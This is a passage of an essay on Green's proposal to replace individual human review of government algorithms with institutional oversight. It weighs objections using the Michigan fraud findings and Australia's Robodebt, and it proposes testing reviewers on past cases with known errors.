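Instead of relying on individual reviewers, Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would move the main check from thousands of individual decisions to the decision to use the system, when someone can still reject a faulty rule.

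One reply is that the evidence against human oversight comes largely from badly designed oversight. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, believe that people can do better with suitable tools, time and incentives. They also cite Sterz and colleagues, who say overseers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and be rewarded for doing it well. Few of the reviewers in the studies where oversight failed had all of these. But Green's point partly stands, because an agency would still need to show that its own reviewers had them.

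Even weak human review may protect some people. Michigan later reversed a much smaller share of its fraud findings where an investigator had been involved than where none had, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. Abolishing human review because it catches too little would leave those people worse off unless something better replaced it. Green doesn't propose leaving algorithms unsupervised, and his approach allows human review where evidence supports it.

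The more difficult objection is that institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too, as Australian ministers did when they approved Robodebt based on inaccurate paperwork. A public review of every government algorithm might produce long documents that few people read, and an agency in a hurry might describe its program as a simple spreadsheet to avoid review. Risk tiering would help here too, by reserving the full public review for systems that could seriously harm many people.

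Green's demand for evidence is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a requirement to state that a human will be "in the loop". An agency could test its reviewers on old cases with known errors before the system goes live and publish how many they caught. For Robodebt, the test would have needed to include people whose earnings varied during the year, and reviewers who could see only the annual total would have failed it.
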